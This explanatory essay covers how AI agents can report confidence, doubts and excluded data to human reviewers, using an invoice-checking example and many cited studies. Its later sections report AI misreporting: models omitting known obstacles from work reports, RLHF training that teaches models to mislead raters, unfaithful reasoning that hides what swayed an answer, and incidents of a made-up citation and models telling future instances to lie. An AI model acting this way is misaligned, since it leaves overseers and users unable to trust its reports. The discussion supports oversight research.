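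The confidence a language model states when asked how sure it is may not be calibrated. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes overconfidence in these models as well established. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

A company can correct such figures if it has records of how earlier cases turned out. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky sorted a model's raw scores for almost 42,000 statements into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. With only 100 past flags, the company could form perhaps two or three groups.

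### Naming the weakest step

An overall confidence figure helps the clerk decide whether to check a flag, but it doesn't show where to look. At 62%, a flag for €8,200 is well worth a few minutes of checking, while at 99% the clerk might reasonably hold the invoice straight away.

Suppose the flag on invoice 4471 is right only if three things are true: the agent read both prices correctly (99% likely), the contract covers this product (98%), and nobody agreed to a new price (64%). If these are independent, the chance that the flag is right is

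0.99 × 0.98 × 0.64 ≈ 62%

A clerk who sees only the 62% might start with the two prices, because they are easy to compare. Confirming them would raise the chance to just 63%, while confirming that nobody agreed to a new price would raise it to 97%. If the agent names that step as the weakest, the clerk knows to check it first.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 18 people. Each of them reviewed two AI-written texts containing factual errors and could check only five points in each. For one text, the software labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. For the other, it listed the doubtful points in order of priority, with a reason to doubt each one and a suggested way to check it.

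With the labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error. With the list, they spent only 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They also judged more of the checked points correctly (72.5% instead of 62.5%), but with so few people this difference wasn't significant. The list differed from the labels in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the ranking.

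Six of the participants worried that the list could break up their reading or make them overlook the rest of the text. A clerk who checks only the step the agent flags as uncertain could similarly miss a mistake the agent did not detect.

The agent also has to name the real source of its doubt. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. The researchers inserted random words into a claim and its evidence and measured how much each word changed the model's uncertainty. A faithful explanation should mention the words that mattered most. When simply asked to explain their uncertainty, models mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones.

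The explanations improved when the researchers used the model's internal workings to find passages that agreed or conflicted, then steered the model towards them. Even then, the correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation was only about 0.1 at best. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

The invoice agent can use the company's records to find its weakest step, without having to examine its own reasoning. If most of the 38 wrong flags were wrong because of a price amendment, the next mistake is likely to have the same cause.

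### How people respond to figures and hedges

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for a series of claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the evidence with a click. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. In every group, people named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was certain or not. They used the evidence less when they had an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

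A confidence figure by itself may have little influence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the effect of that confidence depended on the quality of the explanation.

Wording can also affect reliance. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which starting a language model's answers with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people commonly rely too much on answers that sound overconfident. First-person expressions of doubt are most useful when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise, they may just make people accept fewer answers of both kinds, replacing overreliance with underreliance.

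A longer account of the agent's doubts isn't necessarily better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. A clerk could become more sure of the flag after reading three paragraphs of caveats.

People's confidence in themselves also affects whether they take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved reasoning problems before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time if they were least sure of their own, and 35.9% if they were most sure. That is sensible if their confidence reliably indicates whether they are right, but often it doesn't. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their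 own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

### Too much confidence in one's own judgment

The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on this problem. In 2024, each of 1,501 US adults judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. With each statement, they saw a calibrated probability that it was true, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

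People who saw the AI's figure were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it, so their underreliance was greatest when the AI's advice was most accurate.

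People might underuse an AI's figure because they distrust the AI or because they trust themselves too much. The researchers estimated how participants combined the figure with what they already knew or had found out, then calculated how accurate participants would have been without each bias. Removing overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. This calculation depends on assumptions about how people form beliefs, but there is also simpler evidence of overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true.

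Professionals may have the opposite problem. An earlier study involving Agarwal found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, which is plausible but untested. If a clerk is overconfident, more evidence of the agent's accuracy may not help much. The company could instead show the clerk how often their overrides were right.

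The researchers then tested five ways of dividing the work, with about 2,000 new participants. The table also shows how accurate the AI was on its own.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| People, with the figure simplified to three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its figure | 74.7% |
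| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its figure | 74.9% |

The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's confidence figure for those uncertain cases made no significant difference, because a figure near 50% contains little information. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the figure helped.

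The three-level version worked as well as exact percentages, so an agent may not need to distinguish 81% from 84%. However, the researchers presented each level as a number (24%, 57% or 81%), so the result doesn't show that words or colours would work equally well.

Seeing high-confidence figures also made people work less. In the first experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it put the chance at 50%. This seems to have done little harm to their accuracy.

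The August 2026 version of the paper estimates how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time, and some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with Sol's figure in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how people used GPT-4o's figures, and people might respond differently to a model they know is better.

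A company can't simply copy these cut-offs, because the experiment counted both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

### Uncertainty in nurse scheduling

Displays of uncertainty can fail because people misread them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Some versions showed the range of likely values as a shaded band around the forecast line, with a wider band meaning a less certain forecast.

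Many participants looked for the highest point of the band instead of the widest, even with a note explaining how to read it. Participants scored an average of 0.31 out of 1 with the basic band when picking the days with the most uncertain absence forecast, but at least 0.94 when picking the days that needed a change to the plan. The band also lowered their average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale.

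One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning for extra staff on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain. The researchers recommend putting that kind of advice in the display. For invoice 4471, "check the mailbox for an amendment" is more useful than a chart of possible prices.

In the second part of the study, the tool suggested six changes to a schedule, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted an average of 4.50 changes with reasons and 4.44 without, which was not a significant difference. But eye tracking showed that the reasons drew their attention away from the schedule. The median share of time they spent looking at it fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

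Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons took the place of checking. That is a concern because a planner who doesn't look at the schedule can't see whether a change would cause problems. However, extra text takes time to read, which lowers the share of time spent on the schedule even if people check it just as carefully. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. It also didn't measure whether the accepted changes were good, so it can't show whether overreliance or underreliance changed.

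### Giving probability words a fixed meaning

If the agent describes an overcharge as "likely", one clerk may take that to mean 55% and another 90%. US intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem for decades. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976.

The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It requires analysts who express a probability in words to use one of two sets of terms:

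| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

If the agent estimates a 62% chance of an overcharge on invoice 4471, it can call the overcharge "likely", but that word may still be too vague for the clerk. Suppose a missed overcharge costs €8,200 and a wrong hold costs €20,000. Holding the invoice without a check is then the better choice only if the flag has more than a 71% chance of being right. "Likely" can describe chances above or below 71%, so the agent should give the number as well.

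ICD 203 also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence for the judgment is. Suppose the agent has been right about 62 of 100 flags for ordinary orders and 5 of 8 for urgent ones. An overcharge is about equally likely in both cases, but the clerk should have much less confidence in the figure for urgent orders because a few more cases could easily change it.

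Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. "We have high confidence that an overcharge is unlikely" is hard to understand quickly. The agent could instead write, "An overcharge is likely (about 62%). This figure comes from only eight earlier flags."

The National Intelligence University points out that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. An agent can avoid this problem by giving the number of earlier cases instead of calling its confidence "moderate".

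ODNI also expects analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, state any assumption that an argument depends on, and explain what follows if it is wrong. For invoice 4471, the agent could write:

> This flag assumes no amendment has changed the contract price. If an amendment set the price at €48.20, the company owes the full amount.

### Whether admitted doubt gets advice ignored

A manager might object that clerks will ignore flags if they know 38% are wrong. The nurse-scheduling study gives this some support, since the uncertainty band made planners less confident. One said a warning of uncertainty wasn't much use to an experienced planner.

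But disclosing accuracy can also increase the use of advice. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, people used advice more when they had explicit information about how accurate its source was, whether the source was an algorithm, a human expert or a system that combined the two. They also used the more accurate sources more. The planners saw doubts about individual forecasts but had no obvious way to act on them, which may explain the different result.

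Sometimes the clerk should ignore a doubtful flag. Suppose every flag is for an €8,200 excess and the clerk has no time to check any. The table compares an agent that gives every flag 62% confidence with one that gives 40 flags 95% and the other 60 flags 40%.

| Best choice and average loss per flag | 62% on every flag | 95% on 40 flags, 40% on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong hold costs €20,000 | Pay all: €5,084 | Hold the 40, pay the 60: €2,368 |
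| A wrong hold costs €1,500 | Hold all: €570 | Hold all: €570 |

Suppose an agent flags 100 cases, shows 62% confidence on each, and is right about 62. If wrong holds do a lot of harm, the clerk does best by ignoring every flag, including the 62 correct ones. If the agent instead shows lower confidence for 60 of the flags, the clerk can act on the other 40. Underreliance then falls from 62 cases to 24, but the clerk makes two wrong holds. If wrong holds do little harm, the clerk does best by acting on every flag with or without the extra detail.

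This works only if the agent expresses more doubt about some flags than others. Suppose it starts all 100 messages with "This may not be an overcharge, but...". The clerk from the earlier example, who followed 50 right flags and 20 wrong ones, might become more cautious and follow a fifth fewer of each:

| | Without the hedge | With the hedge on every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags followed (overreliance) | 20 | 16 |
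| Right flags rejected (underreliance) | 12 | 22 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 62 |

A company that measured only overreliance would think the hedge had worked. After a few weeks, the clerk would probably stop noticing it, even on the flags that needed it.

ODNI warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. If developers penalise an agent only for confident mistakes, it could learn to do the same by hedging everything.

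If the agent can't tell its better flags from its worse ones, it could give the 62% once, at the top of the clerk's list. Each message would then have room for anything that might set that flag apart, such as a supplier that often changes its prices.

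## Disclosing what was left out

The clerk may remember that the company agreed to pay €48.20 a unit, which would make the flag on invoice 4471 wrong, however sure the agent is. But the clerk also has to know that the agent never saw the agreement. Otherwise the clerk might assume the agent had read it and found that it didn't apply to this order.

Excluded data is information relevant to the decision that the system lacked, could not read, filtered out or did not consult. The clerk's response should depend on why the system did not use it.

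| Why the agent went without it | For invoice 4471 | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| It never had the information | A buyer agreed to a new price by phone | Ask the buyer |
| It could not open or read it | The amendment is in the shared mailbox | Search the mailbox |
| A rule filtered it out | The agent skips files marked "draft", and nobody renamed the signed amendment | Look through the drafts |
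| It ran out of time | The agent stopped after 40 files without reaching the amendment | Open the remaining files or run the agent again |

An agent can report the last three kinds of gap because it came across the mailbox, the rule or the unread files. It can't report a phone call that left no trace, but the company knows that buyers sometimes agree prices by phone, so a person can write a warning about this in advance.

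Some information will never reach the system. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where a model scores each case from administrative records but only the call worker hears the caller. In earlier interviews, hotline workers were unsure what information the model had access to and wanted the software to tell them.

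### Why a confidence figure isn't enough

Suppose a better agent gives each of 100 flags a 95% chance of being right, and 95 of them are, so the agent is calibrated. The other five are wrong because of amendments in the shared mailbox. The agent can't tell these five from the rest, so 95% is the best estimate it can give for each, but a clerk who opens the mailbox can identify all five.

An agent can also be unsure even if it has left nothing out. If it has read every document and the price clause is ambiguous, the clerk would waste time looking for more records. The clerk should instead ask someone who can interpret the clause.

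Reading about a gap shouldn't by itself make the clerk trust a flag less. The original agent's 62% already accounts for the amendments it missed, so only what the clerk finds in the mailbox should change that estimate.

### Averaging with the algorithm

Suppose an algorithm that doesn't account for promotions forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product. The shop's manager knows that a promotion will add 40 units, so the right forecast is 140. But the manager guesses 160, because the manager also overestimates ordinary demand by 20. For another product with no promotion, the algorithm again forecasts 100 and the manager guesses 120.

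| | With the promotion | Without a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own guess | 160 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 130 | 110 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus what only the manager knows | 140 | 100 |
| Right answer | 140 | 100 |

If the manager averages the two forecasts, the result is wrong in both cases. When the algorithm doesn't know about a promotion, the average includes only half of the promotion's effect, so the manager relies on the algorithm too much. When the manager is mistaken about ordinary demand, the average keeps half of that mistake, so the manager relies on the algorithm too little.

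Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem. If the manager's guess counted for two-thirds, the forecast would be right with the promotion but about 113 without one. Telling managers to trust the algorithm more would improve the forecast without a promotion but worsen the one with it.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average in this way. In an online experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They gave the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

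In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%. This helped even when people couldn't see how the algorithm combined the inputs. That is encouraging for AI agents, because a company can usually list the records an agent had access to even if nobody can explain how its model works.

A third experiment encouraged people to start from the algorithm's prediction instead of averaging, and to adjust it only for information that they alone had, as in the fourth row of the table. Error fell by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so a company can't add them together.

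*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly recommends that companies feeding people's judgments into an algorithm ask how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that the narrower question produces more accurate predictions because people's judgments contain random error. The shop example suggests why, since the manager's adjustment of 40 leaves out the mistake about ordinary demand.

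This approach needs a good algorithm. If the algorithm had forecast 70 instead of 100, adding the promotion's effect would give 110 and averaging would give 115, which is closer to 140. The invoice agent is wrong 38% of the time, so the clerk shouldn't treat its flags as a reliable starting point just because nothing else comes to mind.

The clerk also has to either hold or pay, which leaves less room for averaging. But the question can still be a narrow one that the clerk alone may be able to answer, such as "Do you know of any agreement on this price that isn't in the contract?" A broader question like "Do you think this is an overcharge?" would prompt the clerk to judge the whole case again.

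### Counting the same evidence twice

Listing what the agent did use also shows how far its evidence overlaps with the reviewer's. The abstract of the radiology study by Agarwal and others, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reports that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also failed to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions. Economists call this second mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a general model of when AI advice helps people and when it makes their decisions worse.

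Suppose an overcharge and an agreed price rise seemed equally likely before anyone looked into invoice 4471. The agent reads the contract and puts the chance of an overcharge at 62%, or odds of 1.63 to 1. The clerk then opens the same contract and sees the same €40.00.

A clerk who treats this as fresh evidence of equal strength will multiply the odds:

1.63 × 1.63 ≈ 2.66, or a 73% chance of an overcharge

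But the clerk has only confirmed that the agent read the prices correctly, which raises the chance to 63%. If a wrong hold costs €20,000, the clerk should hold the invoice only if the chance is above 71%, so counting the contract twice would lead to the wrong decision. An amendment would be new evidence, because the agent hasn't seen it.

### Reminding people what the model can't see

Holstein and colleagues tested whether reminders about missing information help. They asked 664 US adults to predict what houses had sold for, using a list of facts about each house and a prediction from a model that had no access to some of those facts. Participants practised on 12 houses, seeing the real price after each guess, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. The most accurate 10% earned an extra $6.

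Some participants learned during practice that the model lacked certain facts. Others learned this too, and were also reminded which facts were missing as they made their later predictions. People who got the reminders were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate. In every group, people using the model did better than the model alone, so human knowledge helped somewhat even without the reminders.

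Participants with less experience browsing homes for sale became less accurate if they received only the general warning about missing facts, given during practice. Later reminders that named the specific facts reduced this harm.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 25% improvement that Balakrishnan and colleagues found when they told people which inputs an algorithm used. One possible reason is that people can't tell from a reminder how much a missing fact matters. Someone who learns that a model left out the heating system may not know whether that should change the price by $2,000 or $20,000. Another possibility is that the people who combined the two sources simply averaged them.

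The clerk's case is easier in this respect, because an amendment to €48.20 would make the invoice correct. When the effect of missing information is less clear, as with a supplier's informal promise of a discount, the message may need to explain what difference that information would make.

### What readers infer from silence

No agent can mention everything, so the clerk also has to interpret what a message doesn't mention. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model this problem mathematically. In their model, an algorithm sees all the facts of a case and shows a few of them to a person, who then makes the decision. The researchers compare two kinds of reader:

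- A sophisticated reader knows how the algorithm chooses facts, and learns something from the choice as well as from the facts themselves.
- A naive reader takes the facts at face value, ignores why the algorithm chose them, and fills in the rest with a best guess.

Suppose 100 invoices are above the contract price and 40 of them have an agreed amendment. The agent can find 30 of the amendments and mentions each one it finds. It can't find the other 10, which are in the shared mailbox. That leaves 70 messages that don't mention an amendment, and the clerk is reading one of them.

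| What the clerk assumes | Chance that there is an amendment |
|---|---|
| The silence means nothing | 40% |
| The agent mentions every amendment it finds, and can find 30 of the 40 | 14% |
| The agent would have found any amendment | 0% |

The second clerk is right, since 10 of the 70 invoices have an amendment. The first is Guo and Spiess's naive reader. The third knows that the agent reports what it finds but is wrong about where the agent looks, so will see no reason to search the mailbox. The statement "The agent found no amendment in the contract files and could not read the shared mailbox" would help both clerks who are wrong.

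Guo and Spiess show that the ideal way to choose facts for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. It can also be impractical to compute, whereas the best choice for naive readers is much easier to find. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two and recommend designing for the naive reader. For the invoice agent, that means writing "found no amendment" in the message instead of leaving the clerk to infer it.

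They also tested their method in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home reduced the reader's loss, their measure of error, by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home, and even did better than showing all 43.

More true information can make a decision worse. An extra bathroom usually suggests a higher price, so if a house is cheap for some other reason, mentioning the bathroom can push a reader's estimate further from the actual price. The result is only a partial guide for an AI agent, because the readers in the simulation were formulas and the algorithm could see everything about each home, while an agent choosing which gaps to mention doesn't know what is in them.

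### A format from systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question, have a standard way to report what they left out. The PRISMA reporting guidelines include a flow diagram that starts with the number of records the search found and ends with the number of studies in the review. In between, it shows how many records were duplicates, how many were screened out by people or software, how many reports the researchers couldn't obtain, and how many they read and then excluded for each reason.

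An invoice agent could keep the same kind of account. For invoice 4471, it might look like this:

| Step | Files |
|---|---|
| Found under the supplier's name | 90 |
| Removed as duplicates | −14 |
| Filtered out because they were marked "draft" | −12 |
| Left to read | 64 |
| Could not open | −3 |
| Not reached before the time limit | −21 |
| Read | 40 |
| Not relevant to this order | −37 |
| Used for the recommendation | 3 |

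The numbers have to add up, so a group of files can't easily disappear unnoticed. The format also helps the company compare cases. If the number of files filtered out as drafts jumps from 12 to 60 after a software update, someone should check the filter.

The table starts with what the agent found, so it misses phone agreements and the contents of the mailbox. Systematic reviews partly deal with this problem by naming the databases they searched, and the agent should list the places it searched and the places it couldn't search too. The table's counts also don't show which exclusions matter. The 21 unread files could all be old delivery notes, while one of the three unopened files could be the amendment.

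A table this long belongs in the record that an auditor might read later. The clerk needs something shorter:

> The agent read 40 of the 64 files on this supplier. It could not open the shared mailbox, where suppliers send price amendments.

### When the agent doesn't mention an obstacle

These formats depend on the agent reporting its gaps, which recent models don't always do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

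OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the two models, covers this subject under the heading "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's summary: both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

The word "known" matters because an agent can't be expected to report a phone call it never heard of. In these tests, though, the agent had run into the obstacle and left it out. Suppose a company tells its agent to compare invoice 4471 with the contract and the latest amendment, but the amendment file is missing. The agent reports, "Hold invoice 4471. The price is above the contract price." That is true, but a clerk who knows the agent's instructions will assume it checked the amendment too.

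Two tests by the developer don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The improvement in Codex is a good sign, since it suggests that the models can report obstacles when asked. But some omissions remained even with the instructions, so a company shouldn't treat an agent's report as proof that nothing went wrong. The software that runs the agent can log every file that failed to open, and the company can compare this log with the report.

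### Choosing which gaps to name

A list of everything the agent didn't see would be so long that the clerk would stop reading it. A general warning such as "the agent may not have access to all relevant information" is short, but it is the same for every flag and gives the clerk nothing specific to check.

A better test is whether the missing information could change the decision. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles incomplete instructions in a similar way, filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. The invoice agent should apply the same test to its own assumptions. For example, if it assumes that an undated price list is still valid, it should say so when a different assumption could change what the clerk does.

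The company can use its past mistakes to estimate which gaps matter. Suppose it reviews the 38 wrong flags among the last 100 and traces 36 of them to excluded data. If a wrong hold costs €1,500 and the clerk would otherwise hold the invoice, checking a gap saves, on average, €1,500 multiplied by the share of the 100 flags that were wrong because of that gap. The clerk's time costs €40 an hour, as before.

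| Gap | Wrong flags it caused | Average saving from looking | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | 30 | €450 | €0.67 (1 minute) |
| Prices agreed by phone | 4 | €60 | €2.00 (3 minutes) |
| Drafts | 1 | €15 | €4.00 (6 minutes) |
| Files not reached in time | 1 | €15 | €20.00 (30 minutes) |

Clearly, the message should mention the mailbox and suggest asking the buyer. Whether it should mention the drafts is less clear, because a single case in 100 is a poor estimate of how often they matter. Mentioning the files the agent didn't reach would probably take more of the clerk's time than it saved.

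Which gaps are worth mentioning depends on the invoice. If a wrong hold cost only €30, checking the mailbox would save €9 on average and asking the buyer would save €1.20, so only the mailbox would be worth mentioning. The agent should also leave out gaps that can't affect the case, such as an unchecked mailbox when the supplier has a fixed price that nobody can amend.

Closing a gap is often better than disclosing it. The agent could read the remaining 21 files far more easily than the clerk could, and a better filter would let through signed amendments labelled as drafts. The company could prevent most of the wrong flags in this example by giving the agent access to the mailbox. It may have good reasons not to, such as confidential messages from other suppliers, and then the agent needs to keep telling the clerk that it can't read the mailbox.

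When it trains its clerks, the company could explain the gaps that are the same for every flag. The agent should still repeat such a gap in its message whenever the gap could change the decision on that invoice, because less experienced people in the house-price experiment did worse when they heard about the missing facts only during practice. The training should also explain how the agent chooses which gaps to mention, so that clerks don't assume it has checked a source just because the message doesn't mention it.

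## Getting AI agents to write explanations people can use

A company may know what it wants in an explanation and still not get it from the agent. Language models don't reliably write checkable explanations by default, partly because of how developers train them.

### Why training can favour convincing text

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell that an answer is wrong, they will rate a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer.

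Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent this way. The agent can write a checkable explanation, which cites the contract and mentions the unread mailbox, or a persuasive one, which only argues for the flag. As before, 62% of flags are right. Raters approve 90% of the right flags with either explanation. They approve 65% of the wrong flags if the explanation is persuasive, but 30% if it is checkable, because many raters then find the amendment.

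| What training rewards | Average reward, checkable | Average reward, persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| The rater approves | 67% | 81% |
| The flag is right | 62% | 62% |
| The rater decides correctly | 82% | 69% |

Rewarding approval pushes the agent towards persuasive explanations, which gain more approval than checkable ones only when the flag is wrong. Rewarding right flags gives the agent no reason to prefer either kind. Only the last reward favours explanations that people can check.

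In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect in experiments with people. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. RLHF didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. Some of the trained models' answers contained invented or selective evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tended to run. These models were much smaller than current ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

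Training on people's preferences can also make a model's reasons less faithful, according to *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025). The reward model, which scores answers during training, receives the stated reason but not what led to the answer, so it can't penalise a good reason that had nothing to do with the decision. When the researchers also gave the reward model an estimate of which inputs had influenced the answer, misleading explanations became less common, at least in controlled tests.

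More recent models still produce false reports. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes six kinds of incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model made up a citation, and in another, models told future instances of themselves to lie. OpenAI discloses such incidents even before it has explained the behaviour, so the disclosures don't show that RLHF was the cause, or how common the problem is.

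### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

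The same Claude model did far better on another test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. They found this kind of unfaithful reasoning in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

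The results differ so much because the hint test counts only cases in which something had swayed the model, while the paired-question test counts every case but detects only contradictions. An invoice agent that flags one supplier too readily might never contradict itself, so the hint test is closer to what a company needs to know. Both tests used models from 2024 or early 2025, so neither gives a reliable rate for an agent a company would buy now.

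A company whose AI agent flags invoices can test whether the agent's explanations leave out something that affected its decisions. It could copy 100 flagged invoices, change only the supplier's name and run the agent again. If 15 flags disappear although every explanation mentions only the contract price, the supplier's name probably mattered too. The company should also rerun unchanged copies, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

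Training can make models more likely to disclose such influences. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to mention when a hint had affected its answer. They then trained it further in a setting that rewarded following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of its answers exploited a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% for a model trained without the first step. The model still followed the bad hints, so its answers were no better, but a reader could see what was wrong with them.

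### Training for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried rewarding solutions that a less capable checker could follow. A strong model solved school maths problems, and a smaller model judged whether each solution was correct. The strong model earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

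Over several rounds of training, the checker became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although they had played no part in the training. Training the strong model only to get the right answer instead made its solutions harder for people to check.

The model that wrote clearer solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. One way around this may be to leave the solver unchanged and train a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The rewriting model would have to keep the original reasoning, or reviewers would be checking reasoning the solver never used.

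The method also needs cases where the right answer is reliably known. Maths problems meet this requirement, but a company may never learn whether some of its past flags were right. And a checker that is given only the contract will accept a flag that doesn't account for an amendment in the mailbox, however clear the explanation is.

Most companies buy a model rather than train one, but they can still use this idea. They could give a smaller model the flag, the explanation and the cited records, and have it decide whether the invoice is an overcharge. If it can't, the explanation is probably missing something the clerk would need too.

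### Written principles for models

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, includes the instruction "Be honest and transparent". *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about the pressure to write convincing text. The passage criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" because it fails people in cases they didn't anticipate.

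OpenAI's documents also cover work that a model couldn't do. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "be explicit" when it can't fulfil an instruction. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar standard for professional conduct, which includes being honest about "what you did and didn't do", one's confidence and any mistakes.

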